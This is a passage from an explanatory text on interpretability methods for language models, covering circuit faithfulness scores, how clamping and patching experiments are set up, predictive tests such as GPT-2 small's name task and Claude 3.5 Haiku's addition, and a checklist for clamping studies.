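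Token frequency is a milder change than sentence structure, and both groups could be right about their own data. Wu and colleagues also describe a case in which, to encourage plural verbs, they patched a circuit taken from another prompt, and this made the model favour singular verbs. But a lack of overlap between two templates' circuits alone doesn't show that the model uses different mechanisms for them. The better test is to run each circuit on the other template's prompts, as *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) does for several tasks. One should first check each circuit on the kind of data used to find it, because of the paper's 59 circuits found with edge attribution patching, a fast gradient-based method, 17 had a faithfulness below 0.3 on such data, and four did no better than the fully clamped network.

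Extreme scores on single prompts are often less serious than they look. On one prompt, the circuit that Wu and colleagues tested missed the ideal faithfulness of 1 by about 20, while most prompts with the same template had small errors. The error was large mainly because the denominator, the change in the intact network's preference between the clean and counterfactual prompts, was small. If the intact network's preference changes by only 0.01 and the circuit's changes by 0.21, the error is (0.21 − 0.01)/0.01, or 20. If the intact network's preference changed by 0.80, the same gap of 0.20 would give an error of only 0.25. Reporting the gap before dividing avoids this confusion.

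### Predicting changes that played no part in the account

Hodgkin and Huxley's success was so convincing because they fixed their constants before computing the action potential. Someone explaining a network can similarly write down predictions for new prompts and joint clamps before running them. A good prediction should also be more accurate than a simple alternative, such as adding up the separate effects or predicting no interaction. The cubic formula that Kadu and colleagues fitted to single patches failed this comparison badly.

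Wang and colleagues made a prediction of this kind about the unclamped network. If GPT-2 small finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, an extra sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause errors. When they added such sentences, the model chose the wrong name much more often. Repeating "John" once more did not have this effect. This is good evidence for the account, because the experiment involved no clamp and the researchers predicted the failure from the circuit.

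Ameisen and colleagues tested a more detailed account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, completes "36+59=". In the graph, one path computes the last digit and others estimate the size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 should therefore change the last digit but not the approximate size. The model answered 98 instead of 95, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, from 6 + 6, but the model answered 91. The experiments support the division into two kinds of path, but not a precise rule for what the last-digit path does when one of its inputs is missing. They also don't show how attention would have responded, because it stayed frozen.

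### A checklist for a clamping study

1. **What did the experimenter hold?** Look for the exact components or connections, the layers and the token positions. Holding a component at its own clean value should leave the output unchanged.
2. **At what value?** The report of the experiment should give the source of the value and, where possible, its dose. Several doses and random changes of the same size help to separate the loss of information from general disruption.
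3. **What could recompute?** Later heads, MLP layers, attention weights and normalisation each need an answer. If the total and direct effects differ greatly, find out which later components responded.
4. **Which interactions did the experimenter measure?** Noising and denoising effects are the minimum for one component. For a circuit, compare faithfulness with kill, then clamp some of the outside components separately to look for effects that cancel.
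5. **Which unclamped behaviour did the account predict?** The prompts should include new wording and cases where the network ought to fail. Check that the experimenter fixed the prediction beforehand, compared it with a simple alternative and reported the misses.
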